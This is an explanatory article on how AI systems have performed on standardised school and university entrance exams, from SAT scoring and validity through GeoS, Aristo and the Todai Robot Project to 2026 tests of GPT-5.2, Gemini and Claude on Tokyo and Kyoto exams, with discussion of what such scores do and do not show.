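# AI and standardised school examinations: the forecasts, the results and what the scores mean

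## What standardised exams are built to measure

A standardised examination is a test that all candidates sit under the same rules and markers score in the same way, so the results are comparable. Universities use such tests to choose between applicants from schools they may know nothing about. Since the 2010s researchers have also given them to computer programs, and forecasters have tried to predict when a program would do as well as a good student. By 2026 the leading AI models were outscoring the best human candidates on some of the hardest entrance exams.

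A program's exam score doesn't necessarily mean what the same score would mean for a student. Test designers built these exams around facts about students, and much of what a student's score means comes from decades of comparing scores with what students went on to do. The American SAT, one of the most closely studied exams of this kind, is an example.

### The SAT in 1926 and today

About two million high-school students take the SAT each year, most of them to support a university application. The test now has 98 questions, 54 in reading and writing and 44 in mathematics, and lasts 134 minutes (Hatfield, 2026, *For the 100th anniversary of the SAT*). Each of the two sections is scored from 200 to 800, so the highest possible total is 1600. The College Board, a non-profit organisation, owns the test.

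The first SAT, held on 23 June 1926, gave some 8,000 students 97 minutes to answer 315 questions. That is about 18 seconds a question, compared with 82 today, and the organisers warned students that they would probably not finish. Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist and eugenicist, adapted the exam from the intelligence test that the US Army had given to recruits in the First World War. Smithsonian magazine's *100 Years Ago, Students Across the U.S. Took the First SAT* reprints some of the questions. In one, students had to give the next two numbers in the series 5, 15, 17, 51, 53 (159 and 161, found by alternately multiplying by three and adding two). The College Board could not find the original answer key, so the magazine used Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to confirm the solutions.

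Over the following century the College Board moved the test towards skills that students learn at school. It dropped antonyms and analogies, allowed calculators, and in 1994 changed the name from Scholastic Aptitude Test to Scholastic Assessment Test. Three years later it dropped the long name and kept only the initials SAT. Most psychologists who have looked at the data doubt that the test stopped measuring intelligence.

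These revisions also make scores harder to compare over time. The average reading score was 495 in 2015 and 533 in 2017, but Hatfield warns against comparing the two because the College Board overhauled the test in 2016 and, among other changes, stopped penalising wrong answers. The move to a digital test seems to have affected comparisons less, since two College Board studies in 2022 found that paper and digital scores match one to one.

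### From right answers to a rank

A raw mark is the number of questions a student answers correctly. One version of an exam always turns out a little harder than another, so 40 right answers on the harder version show higher attainment than 40 on the easier one. Testing bodies therefore convert raw marks to scaled scores, which use a fixed scale on which a given score is meant to represent the same level of attainment whichever version the student took.

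On a recent practice form, a student who gets 40 of 54 mathematics questions right, or 74%, receives a score between 570 and 630, according to the conversion table in the College Board's *Scoring Your Paper SAT Practice Test #11*. The paper form has 120 questions in all, more than the real test. The conversion is not linear. Going from 20 to 24 right answers raises the score range by 20 points, while going from 46 to 50 raises it by 60.

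The table gives a range because it simplifies the real scoring. As the College Board's *Understanding Scores* (2025) explains, the live test is adaptive: each section has two modules, and a student who does well on the first gets a harder second one. The score then depends on which questions the student got right, and not only on how many. The method, item response theory, takes account of how hard each question is, how sharply it separates stronger from weaker students, and how likely a student is to be guessing. The textbook formula with these ingredients is

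P(right answer) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the student's ability, b the difficulty of the question, a its sharpness and c the chance of a lucky guess. When ability equals difficulty on a question with four options (c = 0.25), the student has a 62.5% chance. The scoring program works backwards from the pattern of right and wrong answers to the ability that best explains it. A researcher who marks a machine on the paper form gets the table's range and none of this.

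A percentile shows how a student's score compares with those of a reference group. It is the percentage of test-takers in that group who scored below a given score or, as the College Board counts it, at or below it. The College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles* places a mathematics score of 600, the middle of our student's range, at both the 81st percentile and the 75th. Both are correct because they use different reference groups. The first compares the student with all American students in the last two years of high school, whether or not they would normally take the SAT, and is based on a weighted research sample. The second uses the actual scores of students who took the SAT and graduated in the past three years.

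Total scores behave in the same way:

| SAT total | Percentile among all US students in grades 11 and 12 | Percentile among actual test-takers |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 99 | 97 |
| 1200 | 81 | 75 |
| 970 | 42 | 42 |
| 900 | 29 | 32 |

The order flips near the bottom because test-takers' scores spread out more at both ends, so test-takers are not simply the stronger group. Percentiles also distinguish less between scores near the top. Every total from 1520 to 1600 has the national rank "99+", although 80 points in the middle of the scale separate students by fifteen percentiles or more. A claim that a person or an AI system reached the 81st percentile is incomplete unless it names the reference group.

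### Validity, reliability and invariance

This arithmetic doesn't show that the exam measures anything worth knowing. Psychologists call the ability a test is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning, the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which scores reflect that ability rather than something else, such as practice with the question format or a talent for working fast. Critics of the SAT still object that it rewards speed. Harry Feder of FairTest, which campaigns against the exam, told Smithsonian magazine that a timed test "really prizes processing speed".

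Reliability is the consistency of scores, meaning how close a student would come to the same result on another sitting under the same conditions. The College Board estimates the typical variation (the standard error of measurement), prints a range around each score, and tells families that the range represents a student's ability better than the single number. A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, just as a bathroom scale gives consistent readings but can't measure height.

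Predictive validity is how well scores forecast a later outcome, most often first-year university grades. Researchers can check it without agreeing on what intelligence or reasoning is. For example, the College Board sets its readiness threshold in mathematics at 530, the score at which it predicts a student will have a 75% chance of earning at least a C in a related first-semester course.

Measurement invariance matters whenever somebody compares two groups. It is the condition that a test measures the same ability in the same way in both. In symbols, for every question,

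P(right answer | ability, group) = P(right answer | ability)

Students of equal ability should have the same chance of answering an exam question correctly, whatever group they belong to. One notorious SAT analogy depended on knowing the word "regatta". Students from poor families might reason well but not know the word, which would make the question harder for them than for richer students of equal ability. If an exam has enough such questions, a gap between the groups' scores no longer measures a gap in reasoning. Researchers have begun to check for the same problem when comparing students with language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text.

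### What SAT scores predict in students

The longest record of how well SAT scores predict college grades comes from the test's own makers. In 1964 the Educational Testing Service, which then ran the SAT for the College Board, began a programme of validity studies for colleges. *Scholastic Assessment or g?*, a 2004 psychology paper by Frey and Detterman, reports that the average correlation between SAT scores and first-year grades ranged from .38 to .46 between 1964 and 1985. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in grades associated with the scores, here roughly 14 to 21%.

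*Results and Key Takeaways from the National SAT Validity Study* reports on the College Board's first national study of the redesigned SAT, which covered more than 223,000 students at 171 colleges. Frey (2019), in *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn*, puts the gain in predictive power from adding SAT scores to school grades at roughly 15%, which is useful to an admissions office but not spectacular.

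The College Board earns part of its income from the SAT, so outside evidence counts for more. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, a 2025 working paper by Friedman, Sacerdote and two colleagues, examines the records of 14,620 students who entered several Ivy-Plus colleges between 2017 and 2023, excluding the pandemic intake of 2020. The Ivy-Plus colleges are the eight Ivy League universities plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. The paper measures how first-year college grades varied with test scores and school grades among students of similar race, sex, family income and schooling.

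Students with a perfect 1600 earned a first-year average about 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than students with 1200. (The 0.43 comes from the paper's introduction; the figure is 0.47 in its results section, and the slope in its main table implies 0.42.) The gap is about one standard deviation, the typical spread of grades among these students. By contrast, students with a perfect school average of 4.0 earned less than 0.1 points more at university than students with a 3.2.

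The study had not been peer reviewed when it came out. It covered only students the colleges had already chosen, and those admitted with low scores presumably had other strengths, which can bias the estimate in either direction. Test scores alone accounted for 19% of the variation in first-year grades, leaving most of it unexplained. The result may not hold far beyond elite colleges. Friedman and colleagues cite work on the University of California and on graduates of Chicago's public schools in which school grades predicted better than test scores. One explanation they offer is grade inflation. When many applicants to top colleges have averages at or near 4.0, school grades do little to distinguish them.

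They also checked for bias by asking whether students from poorer backgrounds went on to do better than their scores had predicted. These students did not, and on some measures they did slightly worse. This is reassuring for an admissions office, but it doesn't establish invariance, which is a stricter condition. A test could forecast grades equally well in two groups while drawing on a somewhat different mix of skills in each.

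### Why a short test works on people

The SAT's 98 questions forecast how students will do in a year of essays, laboratory reports and problem sets, even though few first-year courses consist of similar questions. The exam works because its questions sample skills that tend to go together in people. Students who are good at one mental task are usually better than average at others, including many that the exam doesn't test.

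Psychologists call what such tasks have in common g, or general intelligence. Frey and Detterman tested how closely SAT scores track it. Their first study used a national survey in which young Americans had taken the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, a set of ten tests. Earlier work had found that a single general factor accounts for 64% of the variation in scores across the ten tests. They extracted this factor and compared it with the SAT scores of the 917 people who had both. The correlation was .82, close to what one might expect between two intelligence tests.

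In their second study, they gave 104 undergraduates at a private university a test of abstract pattern-solving, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. The correlation with SAT scores was only .48. These students averaged 1372 on the SAT and differed little from one another, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation. Correcting for this raised the estimate to .72, though that figure is less certain than the raw one because it describes a broader group that nobody tested. The .82 may also partly reflect schooling, because the armed-services battery, like the SAT, depends heavily on what people have learned. In her 2019 review, Frey puts later estimates between about 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the sample and the definition of intelligence. She is not a neutral judge of her own result, but even a correlation of 0.5 is substantial.

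The link between SAT scores and measured intelligence also varies between groups, even when both are young Americans. Frey and Detterman wrote an equation for each of their two studies to convert SAT scores into estimated IQs. In the first study's data, that study's own equation gave estimates that correlated .86 with measured intelligence, while estimates from the second study's equation, based on undergraduates, correlated .48. The researchers could not say for certain whether the cause was the revised SAT, the narrower sample or the different intelligence test.

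Inferring broad ability from a good exam result therefore relies on the fact that skills tend to go together in people, and this has to be shown separately for machines. A pocket calculator does long multiplication better than any candidate but cannot read a sentence, a combination that would be astonishing in a person. Skills may also go together in AI models, perhaps in a different pattern, but the correlations above cannot show whether they do, because they all come from human test-takers.

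AI researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An exam becomes a benchmark when researchers run several models on it. A benchmark can fail through contamination, which is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. For example, the answer key to the practice form above is on the College Board's public website, so anyone collecting web pages to train a model could include it. A benchmark can also fail through saturation, when the leading systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The maximum SAT score is 1600, and two programs that both reach it may differ a great deal in what else they can do.

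## The Allen Institute's systems on SAT geometry and school science, 2014 to 2019

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, opened the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle in 2014. Its researchers built GeoS to answer SAT geometry questions and Aristo to take New York State's Regents science exams. The institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, wanted other AI researchers to adopt school exams as a common measure of progress.

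Peter Clark, who ran the Aristo project, and Etzioni argued in *My Computer Is an Honor Student* (2016) that school exams would be a better measure of AI than the Turing test. That test, the best-known measure at the time, is passed by a program if people talking to it can't tell it from a human. Researchers can compare a program's exam score with people's scores, and New York publishes its past exams. The questions range from easy to hard, so even a weak program scores something and a better one scores more. Clark and Etzioni also insisted that programs take the exams exactly as written, whereas a Japanese team working on the University of Tokyo entrance exam sometimes modified or annotated the questions first.

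Clark and Etzioni accepted that a program could answer some exam questions without understanding them. For example, a search engine can easily find "erosion" when asked for the name of the movement of soil by wind or water. Other questions are harder to answer this way. In one, fourth graders planning a roller-skate race must choose the best surface from gravel, sand, blacktop and grass. A program that counts which words occur together gets this wrong, because "grass" often appears near "race" and "sand" near "surface". Clark and Etzioni thought a reliable answer requires knowing that skates roll best on something smooth and that blacktop is smooth. Diagrams also make it harder to score well without understanding, since 45 to 65% of the questions on a Regents science exam need one, as do nearly all SAT geometry questions.

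The Allen Institute's researchers did not claim that a program that passed the exams would be intelligent. Exams leave out conversation, speech and physical tasks, and the researchers wanted exams to be one part of a larger set of tests.

### How GeoS solved a geometry question

Seo, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Geometry Problems*, illustrate their system with a question about triangle ABC, in which line DE is parallel to AC, DB is 4, AD is 8 and DE is 5. The task is to find AC. The diagram shows D on side AB and E on side BC, and the options are 9, 10, 12.5, 15 and 17.

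GeoS first turns the text into a pool of candidate statements in a small formal language, such as Parallel(AC, DE) or Equals(LengthOf(DB), 4), and scores each from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the wording. The pool contains many mistakes at this stage. Parallel(AC, DE) scores 0.91, but the false statement Parallel(AC, DB) scores 0.74.

The program then checks the candidate statements against the picture. AC and DE are nearly parallel there, so Parallel(AC, DE) scores 0.99, while Parallel(AC, DB) scores 0.02. The program also takes facts from the picture that the text leaves out, most importantly that D lies on line AB and E on line BC.

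Next, GeoS looks for the set of statements L that maximises

λA(L) + H(L)

Here A is the sum of the logarithms of the text and diagram scores, H is the number of concepts in the question that the set covers, minus a penalty for redundancy, and λ (set to 0.5) balances the two. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so every statement lowers A and can raise the total only if it covers something new. Parallel(AC, DE) lowers A by about 0.1, and Parallel(AC, DB) lowers it by more than 4. At each step, GeoS adds the statement that raises the total most, and it stops when no remaining statement would raise it.

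In the last step, GeoS tests each option by searching numerically for positions of the points that make all the statements true together. If the search succeeds for exactly one option, GeoS gives that answer, and otherwise it leaves the question blank. Here the search should succeed for 15 and fail for the other four. A student would get 15 from a theorem that GeoS doesn't use. Triangles ABC and DBE have the same shape, and AB, at 12, is three times DB, so AC must be three times 5.

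On 55 official SAT questions, GeoS got 27 right and one wrong and left 27 blank. At the time, the SAT deducted a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer, so GeoS scored 26.75 out of 55, or 49%. On 64 practice questions it scored 61%. Without the diagram parser the official score fell to 5%, and without the text parser to 10%, so the program was combining information from the text and the diagrams. The researchers supplied the letters and numbers printed on the diagrams, so their description of the questions as unaltered is not quite accurate.

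They also gave GeoS hand-made versions of the statements to test how it would do if it read every question perfectly. The official score rose to 84%. Most of its failures were therefore in reading, but some questions needed reasoning it didn't have, such as working out how many sides a polygon has when a sheet of paper covers part of it.

### From 49% to "500 out of 800"

The University of Washington's press release *AI system solves SAT geometry questions* (2015) reported that GeoS could solve these questions as well as the average American 11th-grader. It extrapolated this result to a score of roughly 500 out of 800 on the whole mathematics test, and gave 500 as the 2015 average.

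The conversion probably rests on a footnote in which Seo and colleagues put the median mathematics score, after deductions, at about 27 marks out of 54, or 50%, close to GeoS's 49%. The median covers the whole mathematics section, whereas GeoS's score covers only plane geometry. Rating GeoS as about average therefore assumes that it would do as well on algebra and the rest of the section, which it had no means of attempting.

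*From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) estimates that algebra and number questions with no real-world setting make up about 45% of a typical SAT mathematics exam. GeoS would have left these blank, and guessing would have gained it nothing on average, because each question had five options and a wrong answer lost a quarter of a mark. Even if all the other questions had been plane geometry, its 49% score on geometry would have earned it only about 27% of the marks on the whole exam, little more than half the median student's total.

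Some reporters kept the qualifications. In Fortune, Harris (2015) wrote in *Meet the computer that could pass high school geometry* that GeoS answered geometry questions nearly as well as the average student. Others dropped them. Inverse presented the extrapolated figure as an actual result in its headline, *New A.I. Program Scores a 500 in Math on the SAT*, and Preece, in *Scientists develop AI system that can take SAT exams*, described it as the score "across the entire test". In *Robots Are Now Smart Enough to Take the SAT*, on the website of the American science programme NOVA, Eck suggested that the software "might just be smarter" than an 11th-grader.

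### Aristo and the Kaggle contest

School science requires less calculation and more knowledge of the world than geometry does. In September 2015 Aristo could identify the season in which a rabbit's fur is thickest by combining a study guide's statement that bears grow thicker coats in winter with the information that rabbits are mammals too. It scored about 75% on fourth-grade multiple-choice questions without diagrams and 45% on those with diagrams, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Goes Up Against Fourth Graders on Science Tests* (2015). The pass mark was 65%, but Aristo couldn't attempt the third of the exam that wasn't multiple choice.

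That October the institute opened the problem to everyone through Kaggle, a website that hosts programming contests. Entrants had four months to build software that could answer eighth-grade science questions, again multiple choice, and the first prize was $50,000. More than 700 teams took part. The winning entry, by Chaim Linhart of Israel, got 59.31% of the 2,283 test questions right (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016, *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge*). The next two scored 58.34% and 58.26%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%.

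Linhart's program combined 15 statistical models, and most of its success came from searching textbooks, Wikipedia and quiz websites for text that matched the question and an answer. He estimated that search alone could reach 55%. The remaining few points came from features such as the length of the answers and whether an option read "none of the above". These results bear on Clark and Etzioni's claim that exams are hard to game, because a program with almost no grasp of science could get more than half the questions right, but none of the more than 700 teams competing for cash prizes scored above 60%.

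All three winners thought that scoring 80% or above would need deeper reasoning with scientific knowledge, and the institute agreed. Schoenick and colleagues give examples of questions that all three programs got wrong, including one about what scientists can learn from earthquakes about the history of the planet. One wrong option, that dinosaurs died out about 65 million years ago, is true but unrelated to earthquakes.

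### From 59% to 91.6%

Three years later Aristo scored 91.6% on eighth-grade questions and over 83% on twelfth-grade ones. Clark and colleagues credit most of the jump to two pretrained language models, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which learn from general text before being trained for a particular task. Aristo still had eight question-answering programs, some of them built for explicit reasoning, but the two that used these models contributed most to the final score.

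Both models work the same way. Aristo searches its library for sentences related to the question and gives the model those sentences, the question and one of the options. The model scores how likely that option is to be right. Aristo repeats this for each option and picks the option with the highest score. The researchers first trained the models on general reading-comprehension questions and then on science questions, including old Regents exams kept separate from the test.

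Scoring each option separately causes some odd mistakes. When asked which of four objects would most likely float, Aristo found evidence for both the table-tennis ball and the hard rubber ball and chose the rubber one, because it couldn't compare them directly. It also had several sentences stating that the Moon circles the Earth in 27.3 days, but picked 365 days over 30 when asked roughly how long this takes.

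Aristo's 91.6% covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which by the researchers' count make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Nearly half the exam consists of questions that have diagrams and require written answers. A student who matched Aristo's score on its quarter of the exam and left the rest blank would answer about 23% of the questions correctly. Clark and colleagues state the restriction in the abstract and call their comparison with New York's 85% threshold for distinction loose. But the result excludes diagrams, which Clark and Etzioni had counted among the safeguards against gaming.

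The starting point of the comparison is also slightly inaccurate. The 2019 abstract gives 59.3% as the best score by any system on an eighth-grade science exam in 2016. That was Linhart's score on the Kaggle questions, but Clark and Etzioni had already reported 63% for Aristo on Regents questions. The improvement is large from either figure.

Several checks suggest that Aristo's success was real. The researchers tested it on exams from 2017 to 2019, which they had not used to build it, and it averaged 93.3% on the eighth-grade exams. A version trained on the answer options alone scored only 38%, so Aristo could not have been relying mainly on clues in the wording of the options. The researchers also added four wrong options to each question, chosen to fool the system, and after retraining its scores fell by only about 10%. These checks don't rule out contamination, because New York puts its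 exams online and the paper describes no search for them in the text used to pretrain the models.

### What the institute predicted

The institute's staff put a date on only one of their forecasts. The GeoS press release of September 2015 stated that they were moving to solve the full set of SAT mathematics questions within three years. They missed that deadline. In 2017 their Euclid system correctly answered 43% of the algebra and number questions described above, or about a fifth of a typical exam. Clark and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet reported results on standardised test questions with a real-world setting. OpenAI's GPT-4, a general language model not built for the SAT, scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics in 2023, more than four years after the institute's deadline.

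Their expectations about method were no more accurate. Ali Farhadi, who led the institute's computer-vision work, said of GeoS that problems like these required going beyond standard pattern matching. Clark and Etzioni wrote that it would be "a startling result" if existing data-driven methods proved to be enough, given more data and computing power. Something close to that happened within three years. BERT and RoBERTa were new designs, so the progress didn't come only from adding data, but they contained no hand-written science or formal rules of inference.

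### Ernest Davis's objection

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had opposed the approach from the start. In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a position paper he first circulated in 2014, Davis (2018) argued that exam writers test what people find hard and leave out what everybody knows. No exam includes questions about whether a watermelon fits into a sandwich bag, or whether you can see with your eyes closed. This does no harm when the candidates are human, since a student who can do the physics certainly knows such things, but a program might handle the equations of general relativity and still lack basic knowledge of how things work in an ordinary kitchen.

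Davis went through a 75-question practice paper for the SAT physics test and found only eight questions that drew on knowledge of the everyday world, mostly in minor ways. The fourth-grade Regents exam drew on it much more, but he thought some of its physics was poor. One question listed the noon temperature on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees and asked for the next. The expected answer is 54. Davis pointed out that it is far easier to write a program that continues the series than one that can detect that the weather doesn't follow such a pattern.

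As an alternative, Davis (2015), in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*, proposed tests that any ten-year-old would find trivial. For example, Sally's favourite cow died yesterday, and the test-taker must say when it will be alive again. In another question, George poured a little bleach into his milk, and the test-taker must say whether he can drink the milk if he is careful not to swallow the bleach.

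The institute replied that exams do test common sense, but indirectly. In one Regents question, a student puts one plant near a sunny window and an identical one in a dark room, and the candidate must say what the experiment tests. Clark and Etzioni noted that nobody can answer reliably without knowing that a plant near a window gets light and that a dark room has none. They also worried that researchers who wrote their own common-sense questions would build in their own idea of what common sense is. Davis agreed that the plant question was good, but he judged from reading the exams that a program could pass with very little common-sense knowledge.

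Aristo's results allow a partial check. Clark and colleagues gave it five sets of simple questions without training it on them:

| Skill | Aristo's score | Score by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Handling "not" | 94% | 25% |
| Combining two to five conditions | 80–98% | 25% |
| Changing the answer when a comparison is reversed | 67.1% | 25% |
| Judging whether an event in a sentence really happened | 66.5% | not stated |
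| Counting objects | 6% | about 25% |

The counting questions asked, for example, how many objects Daniel is holding after he picks up a football, drops it and gets the milk. Aristo had earned an A in eighth-grade science but got almost all of them wrong. The 6% score exaggerates this weakness, since Aristo had a slight bias towards the answer "three", which was rarely right in this set, and with training it could do all five tasks almost perfectly. The other results in the table are more favourable to the institute. Aristo often reversed its answer when "increase" became "decrease", for instance, without being specifically trained to do so. Still, Davis was right to warn that a high exam mark doesn't guarantee the basic skills it would imply in a person, and the 2019 paper largely concedes this.

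He was wrong about what passing would take. In his position paper he wrote that the problems "cannot be solved using statistics over surface features" and would almost certainly require major advances in knowledge representation and reasoning. He meant advances in explicit representations of knowledge, which the language models did not use. Defenders of the forecast can still argue that a model like RoBERTa captures more than surface features, and Clark and colleagues think it does.

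Davis was also cautious about his own questions. One asks whether the horses of a farmer who died more than 200 years ago are still alive. In 2015 Davis wrote that he would not be very surprised if programs could solve this kind of problem in ten years. Current chatbots answer it easily, but their success is weak evidence by now because the question has been on the internet for more than a decade.

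Davis's other complaint was that people would assume a program that passes an exam is as intelligent as a person who passes it. He granted that a familiar exam is easy to explain to the public, and thought this was its one serious advantage. In 2013 Stellan Ohlsson and colleagues gave the verbal part of an IQ test for young children to an AI system built on ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. They titled their paper "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System". Computerworld described the system in a headline as "as smart as a 4-year-old", and the Independent ran a similar story. Davis called such headlines absurd, since a four-year-old can chat, make up stories and learn language very quickly, and the system could do none of these. The researchers later changed their title. A year after Davis first made the argument, coverage of GeoS repeated the mistake by comparing the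 system to an 11th-grader.

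## Machines and the University of Tokyo entrance exam, 2011 to 2026

Noriko Arai, a mathematician at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, started the Todai Robot Project in 2011. Todai is short for the University of Tokyo, and the "robot" was a collection of computer programs. Arai wanted the programs to get a high mark on Japan's national entrance test by 2016 and to pass the University of Tokyo's exam, one of the hardest university entrance exams in the world, by 2021.

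Applicants to the University of Tokyo have to do well on both a national test and the university's own exam. The national test was called the National Center Test until 2020, and a similar Common Test replaced it in 2021. Takami, Sekine and Miyao's *Evaluating Local LLMs on Japanese National University Entrance Examination Dataset* describes the Center Test as a set of multiple-choice papers, each lasting an hour to an hour and a half. The university's own exam asks for essays and full mathematical arguments, so a program can gain little by ruling out wrong options. The university's exam carries 440 of the 550 marks that decide admission, and the national test the other 110.

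### A separate program for each subject

Arai's team wrote separate programs for mathematics, physics, English and history. The world-history program searched textbooks and Wikipedia for answers. For essay questions, it selected relevant sentences from these sources and joined them to fit the length limit. The team also turned old Center Test papers into a data set. According to Takami and colleagues, each question in it is labelled by whether it needs outside knowledge or only the passage printed with it.

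Like GeoS, the mathematics program translated each question into a formal language, but then solved it by exact algebra instead of a numerical search. A question far easier than any that Tokyo sets shows the steps: for which values of a does the curve y = x² + a meet the line y = x?

The program first looks up a logical meaning for each word or phrase. "Meet", for instance, means that some point lies on both the curve and the line. It then combines these meanings according to the grammar of the sentence and simplifies the result to

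there is a real number x such that x² + a = x

This formula correctly translates the problem, but the answer must be in terms of a alone. The program therefore has to find an equivalent statement without x, a step logicians call quantifier elimination. Alfred Tarski proved that this is always possible for statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparisons.

A standard method is to find the points where the answer could change and test one value on each side. The number of real solutions to x² − x + a = 0 can change only where 1 − 4a = 0, at a = 1/4. The equation has two real solutions at a = 0, one at a = 1/4 and none at a = 1, so a must be at most 1/4 for a real solution to exist.

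A good student would do much the same calculation here. On a harder question the student would look for a trick, but the program applies the same procedure every time. The amount of computation can grow very rapidly with the number of variables, and a word-for-word translation of a long exam question contains many more variables than a student would introduce. Arai's colleagues had to simplify the formulas so that the algebra program could finish in a reasonable time. Questions about whole numbers, or about functions such as sine, often fall outside Tarski's result and needed other methods.

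### Four years of mock exams

Japanese cram schools and publishers run large mock versions of the national test, and the team entered its programs in these every year from 2013. The results include a standard score, where 50 is the average and ten points is one standard deviation.

| Year | Mark on the mock national test | Standard score |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 387 of 900 | 45.1 |
| 2014 | 386 of 900 | 47.3 |
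| 2015 | 511 of 950 | 57.8 |
| 2016 | 525 of 950 | 57.1 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a standard score of 57.1 puts the programs ahead of about three-quarters of the candidates, enough for a probable place at hundreds of Japanese universities. The jump in 2015 is hard to interpret because the team switched that year from a mock exam by the cram school Yoyogi Seminar to one by the publisher Benesse. If the candidates who took the Benesse exam were weaker, the programs' standard score would have risen even if the programs had not improved.

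In 2016 the mathematics program also took a mock of Tokyo's own science paper. It solved four of the six questions completely and earned a standard score of 76, which put it in the top 1%. The English program did much worse. In one question, two friends are walking to a bookshop when one says "Wait", and candidates must choose his next remark. The correct answer is that his friend's shoelace is undone, because the following lines mention tying a shoe. The program got this wrong, although it had a vast collection of English sentences to draw on.

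Arai gave up the Tokyo target in November 2016. Clark and colleagues cite a report that the project ended partly because it was difficult to build a machine that could "grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". Arai believed that her programs worked by logic, probability and statistics and did not understand anything they read. She did not expect more data or faster computers to change that.

### Arai's reading tests

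After the mock results, Arai wondered how well students were reading if a program that understood nothing could beat most of them. She and her colleagues wrote a test using sentences from school textbooks and newspapers and gave it to about 25,000 people, most of them pupils. Each question contains everything needed to answer it.

In her 2018 book on AI and children who cannot read their textbooks, Arai discusses a question in which pupils read that Alex is a name for both men and women, short for the female name Alexandra and the male name Alexander. They then complete the sentence "The short form of Alexandra is…" with Alex, Alexander, male or female. Only 38% of junior high school pupils chose Alex, compared with 65% of senior high school pupils and the 25% expected from guessing. Many of the younger pupils chose "female". Arai thought they had skipped the words for "short form", which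 they may not have known, and matched up the remaining words.

She concluded that many Japanese pupils get through school by recognising keywords and memorising, much as her programs did, and that these pupils would be the first to lose work to machines. She has since concentrated on teaching children to read accurately. Some of the wrong answers may have come from haste on a test that didn't count towards anything, but 38% correct is low when the sentence states the answer outright.

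### LifePrompt's yearly tests

No program had passed the Tokyo exam by 2021. The next well-known attempts came from LifePrompt, a company founded in 2023 by Satoshi Endo, a Tokyo engineering graduate. Its task was much simpler than that of Arai's team, because it only had to give the questions to models that other companies had built. Endo's slides for the Tokyo government's education council, *Organisations in the Age of AI and the Abilities to Acquire* (2025), list a first run on the Common Test in July 2023, followed by runs on both the Common Test and the Tokyo exam in 2024 and 2025.

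OpenAI's GPT-4 failed every stream of the Tokyo exam in 2024. In 2025, o1, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering, became the first model to pass, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities’ entrance exams with highest scores* (2026). Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) conflicts with this, quoting a LifePrompt official as saying that ChatGPT was not even within range of a pass "last year". But the official also says the rise took "only two years", so "last year" probably refers to 2024.

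For the 2026 exam, LifePrompt tested GPT-5.2 Thinking, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Staff switched off web search and converted the exam papers into images, so the models had to read the text and figures from the page. Teachers from Kawaijuku, one of Japan's largest cram schools, marked the written answers by the standards they apply to real candidates, and LifePrompt added the models' Common Test marks.

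| Exam in 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Highest-scoring successful applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, sciences (of 550) | 503.59 | 453.60 |
| Tokyo, humanities (of 550) | 452 | 434 |
| Kyoto, law | 771 | 734 |
| Kyoto, medicine | 1,176 | 1,098 |

The human score in the top row comes from Natural Sciences III, the stream that leads to medicine and is the hardest to enter. A 50-mark gap there is large, about 9% of the total marks.

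Kawaijuku's teachers have long experience with Tokyo's papers, but the university has its own examiners and doesn't publish its marking scheme. Stricter marking of the essays could erase the 18-mark lead in humanities more easily than the lead in sciences, where more marks depend on answers that are plainly right or wrong. LifePrompt also has an interest in impressive results, since it earns its money by helping companies adopt AI. Endo told the education council that anyone would soon be able to hire a Tokyo-level brain cheaply.

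News reports disagreed about whether Claude beat the top human applicant. The South Korean journalist Hwang (2026), reporting the results that LifePrompt released, gives Gemini 496.54 in sciences, also above the best human. Hwang places Claude below the top human score but more than 100 marks above the minimum pass mark in every stream. Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* (2026), which draws on the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, also credits only GPT-5.2 and Gemini with beating the top human. Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026) is therefore wrong to claim that all three models beat every human applicant.

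### From 38 marks to 120 in mathematics

In LifePrompt's tests, the best OpenAI model's score on Tokyo's mathematics paper for science applicants rose from 38 out of 120 in 2025 to full marks in 2026. GPT-5.2 also got full marks on Tokyo's humanities mathematics paper and on both of Kyoto's mathematics papers. Gemini got full marks on three of these four papers.

Candidates on such a paper have to show why their results follow. According to Asia Business Daily, the OpenAI model earned less than half the marks in 2025 because its written explanations contained mistakes and left out steps. A year later the teachers called its reasoning extremely sophisticated and much closer to a model answer. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better-written arguments rather than from solving more of the problems, and the reported totals don't separate the two. Arai's program had earned 80 marks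 out of 120 on its mock in 2016, more than twice what o1 got on the real paper nine years later. The two papers differed, and one was only a practice exam, but a specialised algebra program could still compete with a leading general model as late as 2025.

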